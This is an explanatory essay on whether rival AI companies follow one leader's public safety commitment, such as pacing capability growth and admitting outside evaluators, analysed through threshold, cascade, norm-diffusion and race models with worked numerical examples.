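# How one leading AI company's public commitment can change what its rivals do

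## What a public commitment is and what it means for rivals to follow it

A public commitment is a promise that a company announces about its own future conduct and that outsiders can hold it to. Rivals sometimes join in within hours, even if the promise is expensive to keep and they have a reason to stay out. By staying out, they save the expense and may pick up the business that the promising company turns away. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities and promised to admit outside evaluators. Within nine hours, leading figures at three competitors had publicly agreed, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

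### The basic terms

A street of small shops can illustrate the main terms. Every shop opens seven days a week until the bakery puts up a sign saying that from June it will close on Sundays so that its staff can rest. The sign is a public commitment, and the bakery is the first mover, the company that makes a commitment before its rivals do. The bakery gives up a day's sales each week, and anyone who finds it open on a Sunday can complain.

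A cascade is a sequence in which each company's adoption of a commitment makes the next company's adoption more likely. When the bakery closes on Sundays, fewer people come to the street, so the butcher closes too. With both shut, the greengrocer has little reason to open, so it closes as well. In a reverse cascade, each company's withdrawal makes the next withdrawal more likely. If the butcher reopens on Sundays in the weeks before Christmas, some shoppers return, and the greengrocer loses more sales by staying closed than it did in the summer, so it reopens too.

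If Sunday closing lasts for years, it may become a norm, meaning a practice that companies follow partly because others do and expect them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people conform to a norm when they believe that others will conform and that others think they should. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a norm in this sense, because people do it regardless of what their neighbours do. A greengrocer who closes on Sundays because the other shopkeepers do, and would think badly of a shop that opened, is following a norm, while one who closes only because trade is poor has a habit. The difference matters for how long a practice lasts, because norms depend on expectations, and the entry cites studies in which old patterns of behaviour ended abruptly.

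The supermarket on the corner never closes, yet it finds staff more easily because the street is now known as a decent place to work. It is a free rider, a company that benefits from others' restraint without sharing the cost. It also sells bread to the bakery's Sunday customers, which is an additional, private gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation to free ride arises when three conditions hold: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Refraining from something harmful, such as polluting, counts as a contribution, just as paying into a fund does.

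Two other points in the same entry apply to first movers. If every shop reasons as the supermarket does, no shop ever closes, and the street has a free rider problem even though no shop is free riding. Some people also refuse to contribute even when they would benefit from it, because they can't stand being exploited. A company's board may feel the same way about going first.

### Promises, pledges, contracts and laws

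The bakery's promise is unilateral, meaning that the bakery made it alone and can withdraw it alone. In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise together, which spares each of them the risk of going first but makes it hard to say that any of them followed another. In July 2023, for instance, seven AI companies gave the White House a common set of voluntary commitments on safety and security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the announcement had no terms on enforcement or compliance. A contract gives a particular party the right to sue. If the bakery's lease required it to close on Sundays, the landlord could take it to court. A law requiring Sunday closing would bind the supermarket too, whether or not it agreed.

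In practice these categories overlap. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes numerous cases the agency brought against companies for falsely claiming to comply with a voluntary data-transfer scheme. California has gone further for AI. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and the penalty also applies to developers that fail to follow their framework. That is small compared with Anthropic's recent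 valuation of $965 billion, which the Associated Press reported in *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026).

Deception law applies only to companies that have promised something, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise making vague promises or none at all. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but each company writes its own, and a weakly worded one is easy to obey.

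Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps that use more than one of these instruments. He commits only Anthropic to the first, letting in outside evaluators, and asks governments to require the same of other companies, which would turn a unilateral promise into law. This is the only step a rival could copy immediately, because the second needs companies in democratic countries to coordinate, partly with government support, and the third needs governments to deal with one another.

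### Four degrees of following

To say that a rival "followed" can mean anything from a kind word to an open door. It helps to separate four degrees, each of them harder to fake than the one before:

1. The rival endorses the aim. (The butcher tells the local paper that Sunday rest is a fine thing.)
2. The rival makes the same promise. (The butcher puts up a sign.)
3. The rival carries the promise out. (On Sunday the butcher's door is locked.)
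4. The rival lets outsiders check. (The butcher shows the staff's union the time sheets.)

Endorsing a rival's commitment is easy and may even benefit the speaker, since it earns goodwill without committing them to a date or number. All the remarks Berkowitz quotes from 12 September are of this kind; Elon Musk's was "Dario is right." Berkowitz questioned whether the companies would agree on what "slow" means and then follow through. If two companies promise to slow down but define "slow" differently, they have promised different things.

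Companies can also skip a degree. A butcher who stays shut on Sundays without putting up a sign has followed in practice but promised nothing, and can reopen without embarrassment. Counting announcements would miss this butcher and wrongly include one who put up a sign but served customers at the back door.

AI companies' safety frameworks show how far apart these degrees can be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks, which roughly meets the second degree. It also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits, so the companies met the fourth degree only unevenly. The index called the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI an "unreliable proxy" for their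 actual safety practice.

The institute's letter grades are opinions, though informed ones. They rest largely on public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that several of the graders share the institute's concerns. The finding about missing audits and thresholds is more reliable, because anyone can read a published framework and check whether it includes them.

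Outside checking is the degree of following a commitment that companies reach least often, and it was the subject of Anthropic's September promise. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei presents such access as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

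### Three questions to ask of any case

The first thing to establish is which companies followed the commitment, how far they went, and which did nothing. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published frameworks, while the institute was still urging the other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish a full one.

Rivals might have moved even without the first company's commitment because of a shared cause, which is an event or pressure that acts on several companies at once. The result can look very much like a cascade. In the street example, suppose that on 1 May the town announces an end to Sunday buses. Three shopkeepers each decide to close on Sundays, and each announces it on a day picked at random from the next thirty, regardless of what the others do. For *n* shops, the *k*-th announcement comes on average 30*k*/(*n* + 1) days after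 the news, so the three announcements come on average after about 7.5, 15 and 22.5 days. To a passer-by who never heard about the buses, it looks as though the bakery led and the butcher and greengrocer followed at weekly intervals, but none of them influenced the others and their order was random.

To test whether the bakery's sign influenced the other shops, we can compare them with shops on a street that lost its buses but has no bakery. If shops there close at the same rate, the sign doesn't explain the closures. If they stay open, the sign probably had some effect. It's also possible, and may well be usual, that the lost buses make every shopkeeper willing to close and the bakery's sign determines which week they do it.

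In the AI cases, the companies often faced shared pressures that could have led them to act alike without following one another. The Future of Life Institute says the five companies published their fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU drew near. Its index is another shared pressure, since the institute says it compares companies to create "reputational pressure" on them. As for 12 September, Berkowitz describes a frightened public and legislators looking for votes 51 days before the midterm elections, and these pressures affected all four companies. Musk quoted the essay and OpenAI's Sam Altman named its author, so at least the timing was a response to Amodei, but it is much harder to say whether the willingness was too.

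Finally, a commitment's influence depends on what still holds years later, so a count taken just after the final announcement overstates it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to pause on their own if their models came near certain danger lines. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or voided those pledges, and some had made them depend on what competitors did. This looks like a cascade in reverse, with companies retreating because others had, and the conditions about competitors are some evidence for that. But, as with the original pledges, each company might have acted the same way without the others' example. Fiercer competition could have led all four to retreat separately, one after another.

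### The companies, and why six is not a crowd

A frontier AI company is a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models. How many there are depends on who is counting. Berkowitz wrote of the four biggest labs, and the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies. The Associated Press, in October 2026, listed six of the biggest players:

- Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021, and which makes Claude
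- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT
- Google, whose DeepMind unit develops Gemini
- SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026
- Meta, which makes Muse
- Microsoft, which backed OpenAI and built its Copilot assistant on the same technical foundation

These six companies' models differ in capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 27 October that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on its index of model capability, with 58 points for the leader and 50 for Google's best entry. Meta led one of the nine tests that make up the index. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put a new Google model in third place with 61 points. A company that slows down for even one quarter can expect the rankings to change during that time.

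The small number of companies matters because the free rider problem gets worse as groups grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example from 1739–40, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows the project will fail if either doesn't do their part. With a thousand people, Hume argued, each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this observation in 1965. Six companies are much more like the two neighbours. They watch one another's releases, each knows the others will notice what it does, and one refusal may be enough to end the arrangement. So the third condition for free riding, that one member's choice hardly affects the others, does not really hold.

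Having only a few companies can also make it harder for them to hold back. Customers who leave a company that does so have few places to go, so each rival stands to gain a good deal by not holding back. The six also face competition from other companies. In October, Artificial Analysis placed the best open-weight model, the Chinese-made Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, though Kimi's were not yet available and were due soon. The gap is real, but too small for the leading companies to ignore everyone else.

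### What different kinds of evidence can show

Six companies are also too few for statistical analysis, so the evidence on whether rivals follow has to come from several sources, most of them outside AI.

A formal model can show that a cascade is possible and under what conditions, but not that those conditions hold for Google or Meta. Laboratory experiments come closer to proving causation, because the experimenter decides who moves first and can run the same game again without a leader. But the subjects are usually individuals who play for small sums and don't answer to shareholders.

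Studies of hundreds of real firms observe decisions with real stakes, and they can sometimes compare firms exposed to a leader's commitment with firms that were not. But they struggle to account for pressures the researcher cannot see, and many count pledges rather than conduct because pledges are easier to count. Histories of single industries can follow a promise for ten or twenty years and show who spoke to whom before it was made, but they tend to cover famous cases, which are seldom typical.

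Researchers can learn people's reasons from insider testimony and from surveys of employees or customers, though not from share prices or release dates. But executives have an interest in how their motives look, and people who tell a pollster that they would switch to a safer product may not do so. Competition law covers only what rivals may lawfully agree on, so studying it does not show what they will choose to do.

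The AI companies' own record is the most relevant evidence and also the most limited. It covers a handful of firms over a few years, during which the technology, the politics and the ranking of the companies all kept changing. The September statements were twelve weeks old on 5 December 2026, so it is too early to know what will still hold years later.

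## Models of how one company's move brings in the others

Whether rivals follow a leader depends partly on how much they like the idea and partly on who is waiting for whom. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models this waiting in a way that also applies to companies, though its main example is riots. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The threshold differs from person to person and marks the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

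### Six firms and one gap

Suppose six firms, A to F, are each deciding whether to admit outside evaluators. A will do it even if nobody else does, so its threshold is 0. B will do it once one other firm has, C once two have, D three, E four and F five. After A admits evaluators, B does too, then C, and so on until all six have.

If B is slightly more cautious and needs to see two other firms adopt instead of one, A still goes first, but B and C both wait for a second firm, and D, E and F wait too. Adoption stops at one firm, although the average threshold has only risen from 2.5 to about 2.7. Granovetter imagined how newspapers would describe two almost identical crowds of a hundred people. They would blame "a crowd of radicals" if everyone joined a riot, and "a demented troublemaker" if only one person broke a window.

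Finally, suppose B is still cautious, but the other firms count A as two because it is the biggest or the most respected. B and C now see the two they need and join. D and E count four (A twice, plus B and C), so they join as well, and F follows. In this model, a leading firm's promise can bring in the others when the same promise from a lesser firm would not. Importance alone isn't enough, though. If the others counted F double instead, no one would follow A, because F won't move until everyone else has.

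The result holds if firms respond to the number of firms that have moved, but fails if they respond to the share. B and C would then need to see a third of the industry move, and A counted twice is only two parts in seven, or 29%. A would have to count as two and a half firms to reach a third. Granovetter ran into a similar problem when simulating crowds in which people gave extra weight to their friends, including friends who held back. In most of the settings tried, this broke a chain that would otherwise have reached all hundred people, and the most common result was a single rioter.

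For larger groups, let *r*(*t*) be the share that has acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this model to a hypothetical crowd of 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed around 25. As the standard deviation increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Someone watching the crowd would not have noticed the difference in thresholds that caused the jump.

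The economist Thomas Schelling worked on a similar model at about the same time, with examples such as pick-up volleyball games, jaywalking and applause. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that a group may have several equilibria, or points from which nobody wants to move. The six firms with the cautious B have two, one where only A has adopted and one where all six have. The critical mass, the number of adopters needed to get from the first to the second, is two. If a regulator forced B to join A, then C, D, E and F would follow in turn, and the regulator could repeal the rule without any firm dropping out.

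Firms can also drop out, which Granovetter's simple version leaves out. Suppose all six firms in the original chain have adopted, and each stays only while enough others do. If A quits, F has four others left and needs five, so it quits too. E is then one short and quits, followed by D, C and B. If D quits instead, only F and E follow, so in this chain a leader's withdrawal does more damage than a follower's.

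Granovetter's crowd only watches, whereas executives can pick up the phone. Michael Chwe, who generalized Granovetter's and Schelling's models, found that the extreme sensitivity to the earliest thresholds depends heavily on assuming that communication never runs both ways. It is easy to see why with the six firms. B and C are each waiting for two others. If they can agree to move together, each has the two it needs, namely A and the other. (Which of these phone calls competition law allows is a separate matter.)

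A shared cause, like the end of the Sunday buses, can produce the same pattern even when no one is waiting for others to act. Granovetter concedes that the threshold model adds little where nearly everyone's threshold is 0% or 100%. But a frightening accident might bring B's threshold back down from two to one, so that B would follow A but still not go first. All six would then adopt, and neither the accident nor A's example would have been enough alone.

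These models assume that restraint becomes more attractive as more firms practise it. But it may become less attractive to a rival that profits from the others' restraint.

### Copying a firm that seems to know something

In the models so far, firms wait until others will act with them. They may also watch their rivals for information, because a rival's decision is a clue to what that rival knows. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how quickly this can lead people to ignore their own evidence. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to copy those who went before, whatever their own information suggests.

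In one model, a safety practice has an even chance of being worth adopting. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. The firms then decide in turn whether to adopt the practice, and each sees the earlier firms' decisions but not their trial results.

1. A follows its own trial. Suppose the result was good and A adopts.
2. B adopts if its own trial was good. If it was bad, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin.
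3. C sees two adoptions. If the practice is worth its cost, the chance of this was 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. If not, it was 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. The odds are therefore 5 to 2 in favour. A bad trial of C's own would halve them to 5 to 4, which is still in favour, so C adopts whatever its trial found.
4. D knows that C would have adopted anyway and learns nothing from it. D faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and adopts too, as does every later firm.

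With trials this reliable, the formula in the paper implies that a long line of firms settles on the wrong choice about 29% of the time. A firm that looked only at its own trial would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the others helps only a little. Six firms that pooled their results and went with the majority would be wrong about 21% of the time.

Copying becomes more extreme if A's trial is even slightly more reliable than the others. B then copies A even when its own trial goes badly, instead of tossing a coin. Every later firm does the same, so the whole industry's decision depends on one trial. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the later firms would be better off if A's trial were slightly less reliable than theirs, because B would then act on its own result.

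Such a cascade also breaks easily. The odds facing the thousandth firm are still 5 to 2, because the firms in between added no information. One bad public report, about as reliable as a single firm's trial, cuts those odds to 5 to 4, and a firm whose own trial was bad will now refuse. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

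This model fits admitting embedded evaluators better than it fits pacing. A company might well take a rival's decision to admit evaluators as a sign that the rival has looked into it and thinks its secrets will stay safe. But the model assumes that a firm's gain doesn't depend on what later firms do. That isn't true of pacing, because a company gives up more by slowing down if nobody else does.

### Views that nobody voices

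In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained why revolutions take everyone by surprise but look inevitable afterwards. One of his cases was Iran. In September 1977 the CIA studied the country and judged the Shah's position very secure. Sixteen months later the Shah was in exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

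Kuran's explanation is that people hide what they think. Someone whose private preference is *x* chooses the public position *y* that maximizes *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*), where *R* is the reward for being known to hold that position and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The reward for siding with the opposition grows as the opposition looks bigger. So a government that most people privately hate can have public support for years, until some minor event makes the opposition look a little larger. A few people then speak up, which makes it safer for others to do the same. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Kuran stressed that people who hide their preferences don't like doing it.

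Something similar could happen inside AI companies. An engineer may want outside evaluators but worry about seeming disloyal, and a chief executive may want to slow down but worry about investors. When a leading company makes the commitment, people who already favor it can say so at less risk, so rivals could change course without anyone changing their mind. Change would then be sudden and very hard to predict, because people in the industry would be equally quiet beforehand whether they privately agreed or objected.

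The theory fits employees better than companies. Kuran assumes that each person has too little influence to affect the outcome, and so ignores the outcome when choosing what to say. The head of one of six leading companies can't assume their own influence is that small.

Kuran's theory also gives a reason to distrust the last people to join. As the Shah's defeat became likelier, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini's side, and those who liked the Shah most held out longest. By the end, public agreement can hide people's private views as much as public silence did at the beginning. Companies can hide their conduct as well as their opinions. Granovetter notes that people who adopt something in private don't help push others past their thresholds, because nobody can see that they have adopted it. A firm that lets evaluators in without publicizing it gets whatever benefit they bring, but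 doesn't prompt other firms to do the same.

### When following becomes the respectable thing

Companies that follow early may have different reasons from those that follow late. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) divide the life of an international norm into three stages. At first, committed campaigners try to persuade governments that something is right. If a critical mass of states agrees, others join in a cascade to gain legitimacy, fit in or be well thought of. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

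Women's suffrage is one of the main examples. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, under strong pressure from movements at home. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from cases like these that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. We can't infer from this that the second of six companies to join would be the decisive one, even though two is a third of six. The figure comes from groups of roughly 60 and 180 states, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no criteria for predicting when a norm will tip. Many norms never do. The temperance movement, for example, failed to reach a critical mass even though it involved many of the same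 people as the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery.

It also matters who joins. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm can't achieve its purpose without that state, or if the state has unusual moral standing. But the land-mine norm spread although the United States, Russia and China opposed it, and Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm take off. A land-mine ban does some good in every country that keeps it. Similarly, embedded evaluators can find problems in one company whatever its rivals do. Pacing is different because almost every frontier AI company is critical to it.

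Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for excuses as a way to detect a norm before everyone obeys it. The United States felt it had to explain why it still needed land mines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if the norm against them had no force. Similarly, when a company explains at length why it won't match a rival's commitment, that suggests the commitment has some force as a norm.

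Sociologists who study organizations have a less flattering account of late followers. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes how Walter Powell watched colourfully dressed students change into muted business clothes before job interviews. In 1983 Powell and Paul DiMaggio published a theory of why organizations in the same field grow alike. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000 reprint) names three pressures: coercive (laws and powerful partners), mimetic (copying others when the right course is unclear) and normative (the shared standards of a profession). *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) notes that DiMaggio and Powell did not claim that growing alike matters more than growing apart.

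The best-known evidence is a 1983 study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker of cities that adopted civil service reform. Where the state required the reform, it spread quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and a city's own characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption. Staw and Epstein (2000) cite this study for the wider finding that practical need explains less as an innovation spreads. The usual reading is that early cities adopted the reform to solve a problem, while later ones did so to look legitimate.

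That reading is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Late adopters in an informational cascade also disregard their own circumstances, because they believe the early adopters knew something. The practice may also have become cheaper. A weak link between need and adoption rules out need as the motive, but it doesn't show which motive replaced it.

### Speed, sincerity and durability

The models differ in how fast they expect rivals to follow, whether the followers mean it, and how long the practice lasts.

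| Model | Speed | Sincerity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Step by step, or a dead stop at a gap | Unknown, since a threshold reveals nothing about what a firm thinks is right | Fragile if the firms most willing to act drop out |
| Informational cascade | Very fast after the first one or two firms | Followers believe the practice pays, on thin evidence | Breaks when modest new information arrives |
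| Hidden preferences | Long silence, then a rush | High among early joiners, doubtful among late ones | Poor if many late joiners are pretending |
| Norm life cycle | Slow up to a critical mass, then quick | Conviction at first, then a wish for approval | Strong once people take the norm for granted |
| Copying for legitimacy | Gradual, unless a law requires it | Low among late adopters, who may copy only the outward form | Can outlast evidence that the practice doesn't pay |

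How quickly rivals respond is a poor way to tell these models apart. The rival executives who endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours could have been deferring to a company they thought well informed, voicing an opinion they already held or trying to look responsible. They may also have been predicting what the others would do. *Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process* distinguishes theories in which managers estimate how many firms will eventually adopt from theories in which they look at which firms already have. Six companies that watch one another closely are well placed to make such estimates, and a firm that expects the others to join can act without waiting for them. Battaglini and Palfrey found that collective action in very large groups of forward-looking people succeeds either instantly or never, but that result may not apply to a group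 of six.

Firms' reactions to bad news are better evidence of which model applies. If a report showed that embedded evaluators cost far more than expected, firms in an informational cascade should start dropping them at once, while firms that wanted to look respectable should keep them, at least on paper. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* found that, in its model, bandwagons can continue even when firms hear that earlier adopters lost money. More than one process may be at work in the same industry. Bui's *On the Diffusion of Administrative Innovation* reviewed four theories of how management practices spread and concluded that each probably holds only under certain conditions.

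### Can anyone see a threshold in advance?

The threshold model can explain any outcome afterwards, because anyone can infer a gap in the thresholds if nobody followed and no gap if everyone did. Granovetter admits that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, but compares them to demand curves, which economists find useful even though nobody observes them in full.

Researchers can infer thresholds from one group and use them to predict what another will do. Granovetter describes a 1977 test by David Dozier, who used records from 23 Korean villages showing when each woman first used family planning, to the month. Dozier treated the order of adoption in 18 villages as a measure of thresholds, identified the personal characteristics associated with high and low thresholds, and used them to predict the outcome in the other five villages. When those characteristics explained more than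 half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods, and often almost perfectly. When they explained less than half, it did worse than those methods. Granovetter urges caution even about the successes, because some of the characteristics can't have been measured before the period began.

Researchers have no second set of frontier AI companies on which to practise estimating thresholds. Inferring thresholds from the order of adoption is also risky when the companies may be responding to a shared cause. The three shops that lost their buses, for example, would appear to have thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 even if none of them had influenced the others. Granovetter says that thresholds are specific to a situation, so researchers cannot assume that a company's threshold from its last decision still applies. According to *The dynamic threshold model of bandwagon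 innovations*, a firm's threshold can also change after it adopts, so that it later resists what it once accepted.

With so few companies, though, researchers can ask each one what its threshold is. A company can also put its threshold in writing by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act if named others do the same. Some AI companies have published something close to this by making their pause pledges depend on what competitors do. They may not mean it, and a company that wants to look willing without ever having to act can name a condition it expects its rivals never to meet.

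## Models of when rivals match restraint and when they exploit it

Economists call companies' choices strategic complements if one company's restraint makes restraint more attractive to its rivals, and strategic substitutes if it makes restraint less attractive. The threshold models covered only complements.

### The penalty that changes a rival's mind

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each either race or restrain themselves. The table shows their profits, with A's first.

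| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A races, B earns 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If A restrains itself, B earns 9 by racing and 6 by restraining itself, because B can now win A's customers by racing. A's restraint therefore increases what B gives up by restraining itself from 1 to 3, so the choices are substitutes. B races, and A earns 3 instead of the 4 it earned before it tried to lead.

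Now suppose that customers and employees think badly of a company that keeps racing after its rival has stopped, and that this costs the company *p*. Neither company pays this penalty while both race, because neither looks worse than the other. If A stops, B earns 6 from restraint or 9 − *p* from racing, so it matches A if the penalty is more than 3. With a penalty of 4, B would earn only 5 by racing, and A raises its profit from 4 to 6 by leading.

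The choices become complements at a lower penalty, 2, because above that point B loses less by holding back once A has done so than it would have before. If the penalty is between 2 and 3, A's example makes restraint more attractive to B, but B still races, so an observer would see no effect. Even with a penalty of 4, B is better off racing as long as A races, so one of them has to hold back first.

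### When a good example backfires

The best-known case of substitutes comes from pollution. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) models what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Each country in the model benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own, and each further tonne cut is worth a little less than the one before. So when one country cuts more, further cuts are worth less to the others, and they cut less.

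*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) restates the model and gives the size of this response. For each extra tonne that others cut, a country changes its own cut by *B*″/(*C*″ − *B*″), where *C*″ is how fast the cost of a further tonne rises and *B*″, a negative number, is how fast its benefit falls. This is always between 0 and −1. If the cost of a further tonne rises as fast as its benefit falls, it is −1/2, so when one country cuts an extra 10 million tonnes, its neighbour cuts 5 million fewer, and total emissions fall by only 5 million.

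The outcome can be worse if the countries negotiate after the leader has cut its emissions. The leader has already given away something it could have traded, and the others have less to gain from a deal because they already benefit from its cuts. Hoel found that total emissions could end up higher than if the leader had done nothing, and concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its own government to cut alone.

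A company that slows down runs a similar risk, though some of the damage has a different cause. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) distinguishes free riding from carbon leakage, in which polluting production moves to countries that haven't cut emissions. For AI companies, the equivalent of leakage would be customers and researchers leaving for a rival, which could happen even if the rival gave no thought to safety.

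Brandt thinks Hoel's conclusion is too pessimistic because it leaves out what countries can learn from one another. Suppose nobody knows how expensive cuts are, but the cost is similar everywhere. A country that pays to find out, and learns that cuts are cheap, can prove this by making cuts that would be foolish if they were expensive, but not by simply announcing it. Other countries then learn that their own costs are low and cut more. Like the theory of informational cascades, this argument applies better to embedded evaluators than to pacing, because everyone already knows that slowing down loses ground to competitors.

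Brandt warns that the country that moves first has probably overestimated how strongly the others will respond, because it is usually the one that expects the strongest response. Auction winners often overestimate the value of the prize for the same reason. An unusually hopeful chief executive would likewise overestimate how strongly rivals will respond.

### The first model of an AI race

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that a journal published in 2016. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity *e*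 measures how much they mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) whenever *μ* is less than *en*. This chance rises with the number of teams, *n*, and the enmity between them, *e*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

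Knowledge also increases the risk of disaster, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If the two teams in their model learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays there if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

The teams choose their safety levels simultaneously and only once, so no team can lead or follow. The model explains why companies might neglect safety, but it can't predict what they would do after one of them publicly stopped.

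### One lab slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among *N* labs, three in the main example. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. The finish line is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab with a larger share reaches it sooner but with less safety knowledge, which in the main example means more danger on the way. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a stake *B*, its value as a business, and one lab also wins a prize *Π* for commercial leadership. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 8%, so arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize.

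Lab *n* maximizes the product of three things:

- the chance that everyone survives, exp(−Σ*H*(*x*)/*N*), where *x* is a lab's research share, *H* is the danger that share creates, and the sum runs over all the labs
- a discount for waiting, exp(−*rT*), where *T* is lab *n*'s own arrival date and *r* is the monthly discount rate
- its expected winnings, *Πp* + *B*, where *p* is its chance of the prize

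Gan finds that when *N* labs are level in a race and one slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize (*Π*) is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake (*B*), and speed up if it is worth less. For rivals to slow, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake with three labs and more than 24 times with six.

When one lab slows, its rivals share the chance of the prize that it gives up, and this has two opposing effects on them. As a rival's chance rises from one in six towards one in two, the same extra effort raises that chance by more, which tempts the rival to speed up. But the rival also expects to win more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a further gain in its odds adds proportionately less to what it already has. The second effect is stronger when the prize is large.

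Equivalently, the prize must exceed a fraction (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) of everything the labs stand to own. For three labs, that fraction is a half. In an industry of six, rivals answer a small slowdown with restraint only if more than four-fifths of the value goes to a single winner. But a prize that large also makes every lab race harder in the first place.

Gan's main example has three labs and a prize of exactly three times the stake, so the rivals do not react to a very small slowdown, though they do react to a large one. The labs start with half their computing power in capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

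| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk with one lab restrained | Catastrophe risk with the same rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one lab's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Little of this comes from the rivals' response. If the rivals had carried on at 50% in the last case, the risk under Gan's formula would still have fallen to about 61%. The restrained lab's own slowdown therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 points, and the rivals' response for about 4.

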